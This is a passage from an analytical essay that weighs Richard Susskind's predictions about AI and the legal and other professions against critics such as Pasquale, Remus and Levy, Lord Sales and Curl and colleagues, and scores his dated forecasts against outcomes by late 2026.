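Gardner was convinced that technology would fundamentally disrupt many, if not all, existing professions. He also agreed that many lawyers and accountants were now best thought of as business people, loyal to their companies' profits. But he doubted that disruption would end professions as such. New ones might form around managing data and algorithms, or around problems such as climate change and longer lives.

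He had mixed views on whether to welcome the change. He accepted that people without much money would be better off, and to that extent he was a utilitarian. But he worried about what would replace work in human life, who would own the new systems, and what users should do when two systems gave opposite advice. He also regarded the true professional, who spends years mastering a field to serve others, as a remarkable human achievement that he did not want to lose.

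Gardner and his wife invited the Susskinds to present their ideas to the American Philosophical Society in April 2017. In *The Future of the Professoriate*, Gardner recalled that the scholars there kept asking whether machines could raise new questions as well as answer existing ones. When someone asked about the arts, Richard Susskind replied that people would still admire works made by humans, as they admire a great chess player who loses to a computer. Such admiration is a good reason for people to keep making art but a much weaker one for clients to keep paying lawyers.

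Gardner has since conceded more about what machines can do. In 2017 he thought programs might take over much of the teaching of older students, but was less sure about the young. By 2025, according to NDTV's *AI could transform schools by 2050, experts say at Harvard education forum*, he suggested that AI might soon handle three of the five kinds of mind he had described in an earlier book: the disciplined, the synthesising and the creative. The other two are the respectful and the ethical. In *Keeping an Open—and Optional—Mind About AI*, a 2026 interview in Education Next, he expected well-designed AI to "outperform even the most gifted instructor" and wanted children to be free to learn with it from about the age of ten. His worries about ownership and trust still apply, because they do not depend on machines being poor teachers.

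### Outcome-thinking

Richard Susskind's general answer to such critics is outcome-thinking. In *AI, work and ‘outcome-thinking’*, Susskind (2018) recalls telling two thousand neurosurgeons that patients really want health, not neurosurgeons. He predicted that in about 50 years people would find it remarkable that surgeons used to cut heads open. In his view, asking whether robots could perform brain surgery is the wrong question, because non-invasive treatments would make the surgery unnecessary.

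Susskind applies the same reasoning to courts. No machine was close to delivering a barrister's closing speech, but an online court, where the parties submit evidence and arguments electronically, does not need closing speeches. He also asks whether anyone would hold back an affordable vaccine against all cancers to protect the livelihoods of cancer doctors. In his view, professionals who insist that clients will always need a human adviser confuse means with ends.

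The vaccine is a persuasive example because everyone wants the same result and can tell whether it has been achieved. Pasquale's cases lack both features. Susskind writes that litigants want their disputes resolved "fairly and with finality", but the two sides usually disagree about what is fair. Fairness also depends partly on the process, such as whether the loser had a chance to answer the other side's case. A test based on what clients want also leaves out people whom professional duties protect from clients, such as an opponent whom a lawyer may not deceive. Even in Susskind's online court, human judges make the decision.

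Outcome-thinking also assumes that someone has identified the right outcome. Gardner summarised the Susskinds' approach as defining the problem a professional solves and then working out how far a machine could solve it. If Pasquale is right that professionals often define the problem themselves, this approach leaves part of their work out of the comparison.

Susskind accepts three limitations. Some ways of working may be valuable in themselves, although he struggled to think of any and did not accept the courtroom as a general example. A new system must also be sustainable, so some of the old people and processes may have to stay to feed it. What clients want may also differ from what they need. He calls these qualifications "peripheral" to his main point, but the gap between wants and needs is central in law and medicine, where people often seek advice because they don't know what they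 need. Remus and Levy value counsel for the same reason.

### Uncertainty and conflicting values

In the 2017 version, Susskind and Susskind also replied to the objection about judgement by asking what problem judgement solves. They argued that people consult professionals because they are uncertain, so the right question was whether a machine could handle uncertainty better than a person. They thought it could "in many cases", and gave the skin cancer system as an example.

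Susskind makes the argument more confidently in the new chapter of *The Future of Law*. As Rose quotes him, he compares asking whether AI can exercise judgement to asking whether submarines can swim. He argues that people use judgement to manage uncertainty, drawing on "modest mini-databases of personal experience", while machines draw on vast training data. He says machines can "manifestly and absolutely" handle uncertainty, and concludes that "the judgement objection falls away".

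The argument works well for uncertainty about facts. More past cases generally help in judging whether a lesion is cancerous or how a court will probably rule, and a machine can draw on far more of them than any person.

Pasquale's cases would still require judgement even if all such uncertainty disappeared. If a system could tell a family exactly how long a patient would live with and without treatment, and in what condition, the family would still have to decide whether the extra weeks were worth the suffering. Even if an insurer knew precisely how many patients would miss appointments at each distance from a specialist, someone would have to decide how many missed appointments a lower premium could justify. Pasquale also raises the problem of accountability, holding that society marks the importance of such decisions by making a human directly responsible for them.

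Susskind could give a better answer than the one about uncertainty by arguing that people other than doctors and lawyers could be responsible for these decisions. A machine might set out the options clearly and leave the choice to the patient, so that the doctor's values played no part. A legislature might fix the maximum distance, and software could then apply it. Pasquale therefore makes a stronger case for leaving conflicts of values to people than for leaving them to licensed professionals. Professionals seem hardest to replace when a conflict arises during their work and must be settled immediately, as when a lawyer discovers during a trial that a client has lied to the court.

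Lawyers also tell Susskind that clients need empathy. In a speech that Rose reported, he replied that machines might come to recognise and respond to emotions better than people. He said that people in a study had preferred hugs from robots to hugs from humans. On this basis he expects even family law to do without most traditional lawyers. In 2016, Pasquale doubted that a robot could comfort a housebound old person by saying that friends and family cared. Outcome-thinking does not easily explain that doubt, because part of the comfort of a visit is that somebody chose to come.

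Susskind concedes, in his possible exception for criminal law, that human involvement may matter in itself, although in 2018 he could hardly think of a working practice where it did. It is hard to see why this should apply only to crime, since taking a child from its parents can matter as much to a family as a prison sentence. Yet Susskind expects machines to play a large part in family law.

### Whether anyone could supervise the machines

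Susskind forecasts that in the early 2030s a human in the loop will be more likely to lower performance than to raise it. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, later argued in a November speech to a conference on AI and the legal profession that the legal system must invest in people who can supervise AI (Hilborne, 2026, *Sales*).

Lord Sales was concerned about how lawyers acquire judgement. A junior reads 50 cases and gradually learns which ones matter, or drafts a note and watches a senior colleague criticise it. A firm that gives this work to AI may become more productive this year but fail to develop its own experts for the next ten. Judges who stopped researching and writing would lose their skills too. Few people would then be able to check an AI judgment, so a rule that humans must check every one would achieve little.

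He proposed that some lawyers may need to train by researching, drafting and reasoning without AI. Firms might choose a smaller "expert cadre" and spend much more on each member. Susskind himself requires that a new system be sustainable, which supports this proposal, at least for as long as AI needs checking.

The two men differ less about jobs. Lord Sales told the conference that the number of lawyers needed for the same amount of work "may fall sharply". Hilborne also reported that Lord Sales was open to experiments in which AI decided low-value civil disputes, or made the first decision in planning and welfare cases, subject to review by a human court. He considered serious criminal proceedings "a very different matter".

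Trials could show, for each kind of task, whether a human reviewer improves or worsens results. But Susskind himself has complained, in Legal Futures' *Susskind ends time as LCJ’s tech adviser as he predicts AI future*, that law has no "systematic method" for comparing AI systems, and he contrasted this with the testing of new medicines. Until lawyers have such a method, his claim about the human in the loop remains a conjecture.

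Accuracy is only one reason to keep a human reviewer. An official who reviews a refusal of benefits can hear the claimant's objections, give reasons and overturn the decision. A court might reasonably want that official even if this led to a few more mistakes, but only if the official still has the skill to disagree with the machine's decision.

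## Whether the timelines held

Susskind's claim about human reviewers can't be tested until the early 2030s, but he has been making forecasts for 30 years, and the dates he gave for several earlier ones have passed. Some critics thought those dates were too early, and others thought they were too vague to check.

### Objections about timing

Remus and Levy complained that the Susskinds' forecasts were vague. They admitted that their own analysis might underestimate radical innovation, but held that people who predict such innovation have "some responsibility to explain their reasoning". An argument that simply cites the growth of computing power or points to an undefined future, they wrote, "defies proof or refutation". Their example was the Susskinds' claim that the professions would give way in a "fully fledged, technology-based Internet society", a stage with no date and no agreed sign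 of its arrival. Levy himself told Pat Murphy, a reporter for BridgeTower Media, that he would not guess how AI would have changed the legal profession in 50 years.

The complaint is only partly fair, because the Susskinds do explain their reasoning. But it is right about the job forecast, since they predict unemployment in "decades" without giving a year by which the prediction could be judged wrong.

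*The End of Lawyers? (That’ll be the day)*, written in about 2009 by Seymour Trachimovsky, a former general counsel of DuPont Canada, disputed both the direction and the timing of the change Susskind predicted. Trachimovsky agreed that technology had already changed legal practice radically, and for the better, but complained that Susskind had no figures on trends in legal work or on how fast law firms were adopting technology. He also expected demand for custom advice to grow, because legislatures produce a huge volume of new rules and leave some ambiguous on purpose. Lawyers also usually face another party whose interests conflict with their client's, which makes standard documents less useful than Susskind supposed. Trachimovsky gave no figures or dates either, so his forecast is equally hard to test.

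His review quotes a time scale from the 2008 book. Susskind did not expect lawyers to disappear "in the next twenty or thirty years at least", but he did expect "significantly fewer lawyers providing traditional consultative advisory service". The first forecast covers the period to 2028 or 2038, but it is unclear whether the second has the same deadline.

Andrew Boon, who reviewed the same book for Jotwell in 2010, mainly criticised the book rather than its thesis. He thought Susskind had made a straw man of the lawyer who insists that "computers cannot replace legal work", when most lawyers were probably open to anything that helped their business. Boon also doubted that new technology would force lawyers to change. In his experience, they completed the move to a computerised system only when compelled, as when courts require firms to file claims electronically. If so, the pace of change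 depends more on courts and governments than on inventors.

More than a decade later, SCL's *BOOK REVIEW* of the third edition of *Tomorrow's Lawyers* similarly complained that Susskind sometimes seemed to be trying to win an argument with senior lawyers who rejected his predictions. Susskind could reply that such lawyers exist. Rose quotes him as saying people often ask him how on earth a machine could exercise judgement.

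Flaherty agreed with most of Susskind's forecasts but said he had no idea what would happen decades ahead. He suspected that technology would improve lawyers' work by relieving them of its dullest parts. He also argued that lawyers' next step should be to make better use of the tools they already had, and he would give that advice whether he believed the Susskinds, Remus and Levy, or an economist who thought progress had stalled.

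In a 2023 New Law Journal article on the new edition of *Tomorrow's Lawyers*, Roger Smith called Susskind right on the big issues. His reservation was about access to justice, where he thought there would always be a place for human advisers. That reservation is about where the change will stop and does not dispute Susskind's dates for the rest of the market.

Reviewers also disagreed about whether Susskind presented the future as inevitable. SCL's *Book Review* of *Tomorrow's Lawyers* includes the complaint that he did. But a reviewer on an LSE blog pointed to the book's closing pages, where Susskind denies that the future of legal service is "just waiting to unfold" and leaves it to lawyers and the public to shape. This makes his dates harder to assess, because a missed date may mean that people chose differently rather than that he misjudged the technology.

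### The forecasts that have fallen due

| Stated | Forecast | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Lawyers and clients communicate mainly by email | About 2016 | Came true |
| 1996 | Lawyers turn first to the web for legal research | About 2016 | Came true |
| 1990s | Televisions and computers converge in the UK | Within 3 to 5 years | Late |
| 1996 | Legal service becomes largely an information service | About 2016 | Not met for corporate clients, partly met for consumers |
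| 2016 | AI answers legal questions | Early 2020s | Roughly met, a few years late |
| 2019 | Technology mainly replaces old legal practices | 2020s | Not yet, with three years left |
| 2013 and 2015 | More change than in the past century or two | About 2033 to 2035 | Not due |
| 2016 | A more fundamental decline of the traditional professions | 2030s and 2040s | Not due |

Susskind's supporters like to recall his successful prediction about email. He told Legal Talk Network that when he made it in the mid-1990s, the Law Society of England and Wales replied that he should not be allowed to speak in public and was bringing the profession into disrepute. When he said lawyers would do their research on the web, lawyers and judges told him he did not understand the importance of the law library. Flaherty adds that people called Susskind "dangerous" and "possibly insane", but does not name them.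 The evidence for the Law Society's hostility is therefore mainly Susskind's own recollection.

In *Back to the Future* (2013), Sharon Nelson and John Simek, who run a legal technology company in Virginia, went back to the 1998 paperback of Susskind's *The Future of Law* and confirmed that it predicted widespread use of email by lawyers. They also credited Susskind with foreseeing video hearings, online training, electronic case management and the sale of cheap standard legal services. They found few mistakes. Televisions and computers had not converged as fast as he expected, partly because people were happy with small mobile devices, and virtual worlds had caught on less than he thought. They also suspected that some people would dispute his forecast of a less costly justice system.

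The reviewers concluded that the predictions "hold up pretty well as a body of work". Their review is friendly, and they did not count the predictions or explain how they judged them.

Most of these successes are automation in Susskind's sense. A lawyer who emails a client or searches for cases online can still give the same advice and charge for it by the hour. In 1996 Susskind also made the bolder forecast that reusable guidance would largely replace hourly advice. LegalZoom and similar companies offer consumers something like this guidance. In corporate work, though, *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the median partner at a large firm charged $1,050 an hour in 2024, 5.1% more than the year before.

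The 2016 forecast about AI and legal questions was more accurate. Chatbots were answering such questions by the early 2020s, although the blind test in which AI products outscored lawyers on research was not held until 2025.

### Susskind's own marking

In the interview recorded in 2019, Ralph Baxter of Legal Talk Network asked Susskind how he would grade himself. Susskind was cautious about judging his own work, but thought he had the direction of change right and was "probably five years out" on timing. He expected most of the 1996 predictions to have come true within a couple of years, which moved the deadline from about 2016 to about 2021.

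The Susskinds reviewed their forecasts again in 2022, in the preface to the second edition of *The Future of the Professions*. They found that the professions were adopting technology much more slowly than engineers were developing it. The technology in use had mostly systematised past practice rather than transformed it. The pandemic had weakened resistance to new technology, but they did not think it changed their model. They left the body of the book unchanged and said that events since 2015 had confirmed it.

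The Susskinds predicted that automation and transformation would coexist through the medium term. Seven years of automation fitted that prediction, but several years of rapid transformation would have fitted it too. Until they say when the medium term ends, almost any mixture of the two will count as confirmation.

Susskind most recently assessed his forecasts when announcing the anniversary edition of *The Future of Law*, which reprints the 1996 text in full with his commentary on each chapter. In the announcement, reproduced in Practice Source's *OUP To Republish 30 Yr Ed of Susskind’s, THE FUTURE OF LAW*, he wrote that his general thesis "now looks rather self-evident and prosaic". He asked readers to remember that only one person in 25 in the UK was online in 1996, and that most lawyers had not yet seen the web.

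The thesis Susskind meant was that technology would transform legal practice "in years to come", which has no date. In the same announcement, he said the past three decades may have been just "a warm-up". If so, the main shift did not come within the roughly 20 years he suggested in 1996, or within the five extra years he allowed himself in 2019.

Susskind's description of AI in law today also counts against the forecast that technology would mainly replace old practices in the 2020s. Rose reports that Susskind now says AI in law, in the short term, simply means automating and improving traditional practice within the existing business model. He believes that many elite firms, whatever they claim in press releases, privately see AI as a way to make more profit from the usual pyramid of a few partners and many juniors. He now expects transformation, in which non-lawyers handle their own legal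 affairs, only in the long run.

### Why adoption lagged

Susskind tends to blame lawyers for being slow to adopt technology. The legal services company Axiom, in *The Legal Profession Isn't Ready for What's Coming*, its account of an event it held in London, reports him saying that only the clergy are slower. Axiom's survey found that in some organisations as few as 20% of the legal team used the AI tools bought for them. In the 2022 preface, the Susskinds found health care providers more sceptical of AI than accountants and architects were. Architects already had software that generated floor plans. On this evidence, a single timetable for all the professions was unlikely to hold.

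Justin Curl, a law student at Harvard, and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on regulation. American states forbid unlicensed people from practising law, and it is unclear whether an AI system that gives legal advice breaks these laws. LegalZoom has faced lawsuits alleging unlicensed practice in several states, including Missouri in 2011 and New Jersey in 2024.

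Their clearest example doesn't involve AI. More than 70% of Americans sued over debts lose because they never respond, although responding is not complicated. New York has a tick-box response form, but it includes terms such as "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in the form and asked a federal court to protect the volunteers from prosecution. The judge granted the order, but an appeals court overturned it.

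Rules like these affect Susskind's timetable because they can block the online self-help that he counts as transformation. A machine could be ready on the date he gave and still not be allowed for years. He has always said that people will decide how to use technology, but he has seldom included the time they need to decide in his forecasts.

### Online courts

Susskind was especially confident about online courts, which he told Legal Talk Network were "way more likely today than email was in 1996". He described two generations. In the first, human judges decide cases without a hearing, and the court also helps people understand their rights, prepare their case and perhaps settle it. In the second, AI makes some of the decisions. He thought this second generation was worth debating but did not call it imminent.

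Susskind expected online courts to begin with low-value civil claims, and perhaps some family disputes and appeals against government decisions, before moving on to larger cases. He dedicated his 2019 book on the subject to his granddaughter, then aged about one, and playfully imagined her wondering in 20 years why he had spent 350 pages arguing for something so obvious. By that test, the case for online courts should seem obvious by about 2039.

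Most of Susskind's case for online courts was about the need for them. He cited an estimate that only 46% of people live under the protection of the law, and a backlog of 100 million cases in Brazil. These figures show why a country might want online courts, but not whether it could build them. The SCL reviewer who found Susskind's presentation too inevitable also called his vision of technology in the courts "Pollyanna-ish", because the reviewer had seen many upgrades to court systems fail. The reviewer added that people who receive legal advice online may be unable to judge how good it is. Nelson and Simek noted that Susskind had correctly predicted one of the obstacles, that courts would develop incompatible systems.

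The second generation remains a proposal, although Lord Sales, as Hilborne reported, is open to trying it.

### Why counting lawyers cannot settle the job forecast

The size of the legal profession cannot yet show whether Susskind's job forecast was right, because he does not expect the fundamental decline until the 2030s and 2040s. Until then, a solicitor who makes the change he predicted and becomes a legal process analyst may keep a practising certificate and so remain in the official count.

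Remus and Levy's forecast has a similar problem, because growth in the volume of work could offset the 2.5% annual fall in the hours each piece of work takes. Over ten years, which is longer than they assumed, that fall would reduce the hours per piece of work by about 22%. If the profession stayed the same size, it could mean either that clients were buying about 29% more work or that technology had saved no time and demand had not grown.

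In document review, for example, a count of lawyers alone would not have revealed any automation. Managers told Remus and Levy that predictive coding had replaced temporary contract lawyers in parts of the work, but that the number of documents had grown enough to keep employment steady.

A fall in the number of lawyers can also be mistaken for an effect of technology. In 2009, the 250 largest American firms laid off 5,259 lawyers, about 4% of their total, including 8.7% of their associates. The layoffs followed the financial crisis and came three years before the court decision that Remus and Levy treat as the start of legal AI. They concluded that an oversupply of lawyers had done more than software to weaken the job market. Any fall in junior jobs in 2025 or 2026 would need the same scrutiny before anyone attributed it to AI.

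Curl and colleagues explain why lawyers may keep doing more work as that work gets cheaper. Like Susskind, they distinguish the documents lawyers produce from the outcomes clients want. But in a dispute, the outcome often depends on whether one side's lawyers do better than the other's. If AI lets both sides write more motions and examine more evidence, each must do more to keep up with the other. Trachimovsky had noted the opposing party's role in 2009, and Curl and colleagues develop that observation into an economic explanation.

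Curl and colleagues find a precedent in the exchange of documents before American trials. Digital search made each document cheaper to review, but the number of documents grew greatly, and lawyers could raise their opponents' costs by asking for too many or handing over too many. Among the 200 largest American companies, average spending on large lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues accept that the evidence is too limited to show what digitisation caused. They also exempt from their argument work with no opponent, such as planning an estate, where savings could reach the client or reduce the need for lawyers.

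To separate slow automation from rising demand, researchers would need to know, year after year, how many hours lawyers spend on comparable cases and how many such cases there are. Remus and Levy used invoices from Sky Analytics' records that came close to providing this data, but they could not measure a trend because the company's customers changed from one year to the next.
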